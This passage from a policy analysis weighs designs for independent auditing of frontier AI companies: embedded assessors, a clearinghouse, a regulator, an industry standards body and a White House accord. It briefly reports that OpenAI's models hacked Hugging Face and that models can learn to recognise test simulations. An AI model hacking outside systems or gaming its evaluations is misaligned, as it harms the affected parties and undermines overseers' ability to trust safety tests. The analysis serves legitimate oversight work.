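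A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and unresolved serious problems would go to the board. The company would also publish a plan stating which recommendations it would adopt. Particularly serious cases that the company had failed to deal with would later be reported to a government body.

Early trials gave the assessors much less than this. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

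The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues compare the idea with on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. But those inspectors have a legal right to be there, while an AI company that has invited its assessors can presumably ask them to leave. Assessors who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share the staff's assumptions.

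### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditing firms and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. The clearinghouse would also assign an auditor to each company, so companies would not choose their own.

Suppose three accredited firms would pass the same doubtful safety study 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. A company that can choose its auditor will hire the first firm and have a 90% chance of passing. If the clearinghouse assigns firms at random, the chance falls to 60%. The firms would also have less reason to become lenient, because leniency would no longer bring them more work.

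The proposal's weak point is that companies opt in, so one that expects a bad result can stay out unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires an audit. Its four main recommendations also concern the auditors, not the companies. They call for minimum standards for prospective auditors, but these would not establish what counts as a good safety test. The law or contract behind the audit would determine how much an auditor could see and what would happen to a company that failed.

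The Federation of American Scientists prefers this arrangement to direct testing by an agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That is a reasonable worry, but a federal clearinghouse might face the same political pressure.

### A regulator with legal powers

Britain already has expert public testers. By October 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but probably too few staff to use them fully.

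*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and makes recommendations for each. They include having no legal powers to obtain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Filling these three gaps would amount to creating a regulator that could require an outside check and act on the result. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when UK AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

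It also proposes that the government, accountable to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept. No other design gives that decision to elected politicians so clearly. However, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could probably keep a model off the British market, but it would have much less influence over how a company in California trained the model or used it internally.

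The government has moved some way towards the committee's view. In April 2026, a minister said that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named independent verification as one of four principles for AI, with experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The committee's chair, Byrne, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, so they do not yet give UK AISI any new powers.

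The four designs differ most in who controls the auditor and what happens after a bad finding.

| Design | Who writes the criteria | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | The company, lawmakers and industry; auditors choose their own measures | Usually the company, on standard terms; someone else pays from level 3 | Increases with the level | The company can fix the problem before publication; customers, insurers and regulators can react |
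| Embedded assessors | Mostly the assessors' own judgement, on agreed subjects | The company invites them; payment depends on the agreement | Like that of an employee doing similar work | Goes to a senior employee, then the board; government only in later versions |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, but mainly for auditors | The clearinghouse chooses; fees from companies that opt in | Depends on the law or contract | Depends on the law or contract |
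| Statutory regulator | Government, accountable to Parliament | Depends on the legislation | Backed by law | Power to restrict or halt deployment |

These designs could be combined. A regulator could require an audit, a clearinghouse could choose the auditor, and the auditor could work inside the company.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

An audit that finds a problem does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center study of outside evaluations looked for public evidence of what companies had done about the problems found. It covered 449 reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under companies' own safety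 frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, to only 25 of these 179 findings. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one led to binding action.

If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%. Companies may also fix problems during private testing, and those findings might never be published. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the US and UK institutes that led developers to fix safety problems before release. Stephen Casper, one of the Belfer Center's researchers, co-wrote the auditing and embedded assessment papers, so he is not neutral on whether AI needs more outside scrutiny.

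The study is therefore only weak evidence that companies ignore outsiders. Requiring companies to answer each serious finding in writing would make their responses visible. This would be a small burden for them, and the next auditor could check whether the promised fix had worked.

### Too few auditors, too close to the companies

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that companies had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared in different companies' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. These organisations got a disproportionate share of their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study could trace only what evaluators and funders disclosed, so there may be other ties.

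Demand for auditors will grow in 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual audits. Auditing a whole company every year would take far more people than METR's autumn assessment did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in areas such as biology or security, and that an accreditation programme could help the field grow without lowering quality.

The two jobs in an audit, producing new facts (for example, by trying to break into a company's systems) and judging all the evidence, may also suit different people. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for combining them. It suggests that outsiders will need to produce only a small share of the facts. A small team with good judgement could then review a company's whole case while security firms attempted the break-ins. But the reviewers would depend more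 on facts from the company, which is the main weakness of a level 1 audit.

Hiring more auditors will not make them independent of AI developers. *Evaluating AI capabilities* notes that evaluators depend on companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and share staff and culture with them. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour goes further and argues that evaluation organisations are not independent at all, despite claiming to be.

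Brundage and colleagues have a stake in this too, since some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which already do such audits. They propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then risk something by being too lenient, not only by being too strict.

### Auditing without agreed criteria

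A financial auditor can conclude that a company has overstated its profit because accounting standards define profit, but no similar standard defines an adequate hacking test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal for independent examiners inside AI companies, states, "Without these standards, nothing else works". It would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level.

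If a company has promised "adequate testing" and no one else has defined the term, an auditor can confirm little more than that the company did what it considered adequate. Deeper access does not solve this, because a level 4 auditor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran a test as described even if the test was worthless.

Even without agreed standards, auditors can prove some claims false. If a company claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, and an auditor's own test shows the model doing so, the claim is wrong. But a failure to break in is much harder to interpret. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of success at each attempt. An auditor who made 20 attempts would have a 46% chance of seeing at least one success, while one who made 100 would have a 95% chance. If neither saw a success, both might report that they "found no evidence" of the ability,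 and a reader would need to know the number of attempts to tell that the second report was much stronger evidence.

Alfour's objection that evaluations move the burden of proof away from companies is strongest when nobody has defined how much testing is enough. People may then treat a short search that finds no danger as proof of safety, so that the company no longer has to make the case itself.

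The best reply is that audits can help produce the missing standards. An auditor that works with several companies can see which methods find problems that other methods miss. For example, it could record how models' scores on hacking tests change with repeated attempts, which companies can leave out of the summaries SB 53 requires. If most scores were still rising after 20 attempts, a standard-setter would have good reason to require more attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons from the company's experience with evaluators to help produce such standards.

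This will work only if auditors are free to share what they learn. Confidentiality terms could prevent an auditor from revealing that one company's methods were much worse than another's, so contracts would have to let auditors share at least pooled or anonymous results. Auditors who depend on companies for work may also be reluctant to propose a standard that their clients would fail. A clearinghouse or regulator that received every full report could compare them itself.

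The reply is a good reason to start audits before the standards are ready, but not to let companies advertise that they have "passed" one. Until there is an agreed pass mark, an auditor can report what it tested, how hard it tried and what it found. It could also check whether the company set its threshold before seeing the score.

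## The industry's planned standards body and the White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write some of the missing standards themselves, through a new body that no government would oversee. They and three other companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, though no one has yet agreed on what standards the auditors should apply.

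### From an essay to a Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July 2026 calling for a US-led organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

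The three companies began meeting regularly that month, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's report *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). They first wanted a partnership under federal oversight. That plan stalled because AI companies disagreed about it and a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The talks became public in September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the plan three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027.

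The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to press reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about running it. They have not set out its enforcement powers, and it is unclear who else could join or how members would vote. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

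### What FINRA's powers depend on

FINRA's members are the brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules on how they treat customers and keep records, sets exams for people who sell securities, and inspects firms. It can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Fees from the industry fund most of its work.

A purely private body could do some of these things, but much of FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. In practice, that association is FINRA, so a firm it expels usually has to close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought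 a private body probably could not expel a firm in this way without government review.

| Feature of FINRA | Does it depend on law? | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Industry provides money and expertise | No | Probably the same |
| Detailed rules | Members could write them without a law, but the law gives the SEC a veto | Standards without government approval |
| Compulsory membership | Yes | No known requirement |
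| Inspections | Members could agree to them by contract, but could then leave | Unclear |
| Penalties | A club can expel a member, but only the law makes expulsion so costly | No powers announced |
| Appeal to a public authority | Yes | None announced |

Without the law, a company that disliked a finding could resign and keep selling its models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, proposed a remedy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. He wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation for AI, with the Commerce Department in charge, that could certify evaluators, set rules, respond to incidents and enforce standards. Such an organisation would be much closer to FINRA than the body the companies are planning.

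### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Meta's signature is a small step forward, because the company had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code but not the accord.

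The two-page accord describes four layers of checks, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

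This structure is sensible because the internal team, if it takes no part in the tests it checks, could do much the same job as the quality assurance units that the FDA requires in laboratories. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

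The accord had no dates at first. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in mid-October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December, it and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

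| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt "minimum internal standards" for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | January 2027 |

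Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted by Political Wire in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has broken its word, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it nothing to examine until the summer, and still meet the deadline.

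Four weeks is also very little time to negotiate what an auditor may see and publish, and those terms greatly affected METR's reviews of Anthropic. Companies in a hurry will probably turn to evaluators they already know.

### Six companies, six minimum standards

The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The published deadlines don't require the six sets to match or the companies to publish them, although the companies do have to announce their roadmaps.

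Whether Astra passed the threshold on OpenAI's laboratory knowledge quiz, for example, depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. Two companies could give the same model the same quiz, follow opposite internal standards for scoring refusals, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it needed more safeguards. Each company's auditor could then truthfully report that the company had met its own standard. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, but it lets the Attorney General sue a company that breaks its promises.

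Common standards could still come later, since the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but they set no deadline. Three of the six are planning the Standards Authority, which could do that work, but Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are not known to have joined. In the meantime, the task force could ask all six companies to publish their internal standards under the same headings. This would show how the standards differ without requiring the task force to decide which company was right about refusals.

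### The federal bill that OpenAI supports

OpenAI has also asked for legislation. In June, it published a blueprint for a federal framework, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The bill would require the leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

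Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to host such evaluators, so the main change would be that the companies could no longer ask them to leave. This could improve tests indirectly, because an evaluator who works beside the testers can notice that they tried only one prompt or moved a threshold after seeing a score. But a duty to admit evaluators does not specify how many prompts are enough.

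Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. The Standards Authority might supply the measurement standards, but the other two would probably need a law or a binding contract.

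### The case for letting companies write the standards

A White House official argued to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that companies know the most about their own models, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Many of the people best at drawing out a new model's abilities work for the company that made it, and they can study it months before anyone else. A standard written without them might require tests that no longer work.

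An industry body might also move faster. The companies hoped to have one working well under a year after Hassabis's essay, while the EU appears to have no harmonised standard for general-purpose models more than two years after the AI Act became law. An industry body could replace a simulation as soon as models learned to recognise it, without waiting for a legislature. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods.

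The record so far is less encouraging. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. Its guidance on testing is useful but, three years later, still only advice. The official who praised the companies' expertise also complained that they "haven't agreed on anything", a problem that a new organisation will not solve.

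Companies can contribute to a standard without controlling it. McCaslin and colleagues took advice from AI companies' staff on the STREAM standard but made the final decisions themselves.

### Self-interest and exclusion

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith and said the leading companies' intentions must match the public's interest. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. Wheeler also argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that companies' decisions need to serve the public interest.

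Voting rules could let self-interested members weaken a standard, even if most members wanted a good one. Suppose the three founders would agree to require at most one, five and twenty attempts at each hacking task, respectively. If every member has a veto, the standard will be one attempt. If two votes are enough, it will be five. When a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task, one attempt has a 10% chance of revealing the ability and five attempts have a 41% chance. Twenty attempts would have an 88% chance, but only one founder would vote for that many.

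The best reply is that companies also have selfish reasons to want strict standards. An accident at one company could lead to harsh laws for all of them, and a careful company would want its rivals to face the same delays it does. This argument holds only if the standard binds careless companies, which can stay out of a voluntary body.

Other companies worry more about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, since it came last when Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks. But Gomez has a point, because a rule that every model must pass a $1 million audit would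 hardly affect Google and might ruin a small competitor. The Standards Authority could reduce this problem by reserving the most expensive tests for the most capable models, and by giving votes to smaller companies and people outside the industry.

### Enforcement and antitrust law

Competitors who write standards together can also break antitrust law. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the main steel company had no immunity from antitrust law.

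A Standards Authority that only published test methods for anyone to use would probably run little antitrust risk. The risk would grow if members agreed to delay releases together or refused to do business with uncertified companies. Courts have protected some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, so it would be easier to sue if it used the penalties it needs to be effective. This is a strong practical argument for Nguyen's version, in which Congress grants the powers and a government department supervises their use.

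Without penalties, the system depends on companies wanting to take part. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that companies' recent moves towards transparency were good but "only based on their goodwill".

Existing laws could give the standards some force anyway. A company that wrote the Standards Authority's methods into its SB 53 framework would have to follow them, and under the EU's code, tests are already judged partly against industry best practice. A demanding industry standard could therefore raise the legal minimum in both places, while a careless company could cite a weak one in its defence. Regulators have good reason to comment on the drafts even if they have no vote.

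### Which evaluators to trust

The accord's audits and the Standards Authority's certificates both raise the question of who is qualified to do the checking. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned about AI risk.

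Some outside evaluators have personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked on these models are well suited to testing them.

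Nguyen is more worried about money. He writes that AI companies have in many cases paid the evaluators who test their models and hired away the evaluators' staff with better pay. He proposes that companies disclose these arrangements and fund evaluators through an independent nonprofit, which would decide where the money goes.

Replacing the safety groups with ordinary contractors would create different conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations leave out important measures, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its answers vary with the prompt. He is right that variability matters, but his company would also gain from a larger market for evaluations. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models.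 Some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely, although OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models on a small scale in 2025.

A certifier could test evaluators by giving them all the same deliberately flawed model, as in an inter-laboratory comparison, and checking which ones find the flaw within three weeks. The results would be better evidence of the competence of a METR team or a Booz Allen team than their reputations. The test would not show whether an evaluator would publish a finding that embarrassed a client, so evaluators would still need to disclose their financial and personal ties. If the Standards Authority ran the test, the companies would be certifying their own auditors, which is a good reason for another body to run it.
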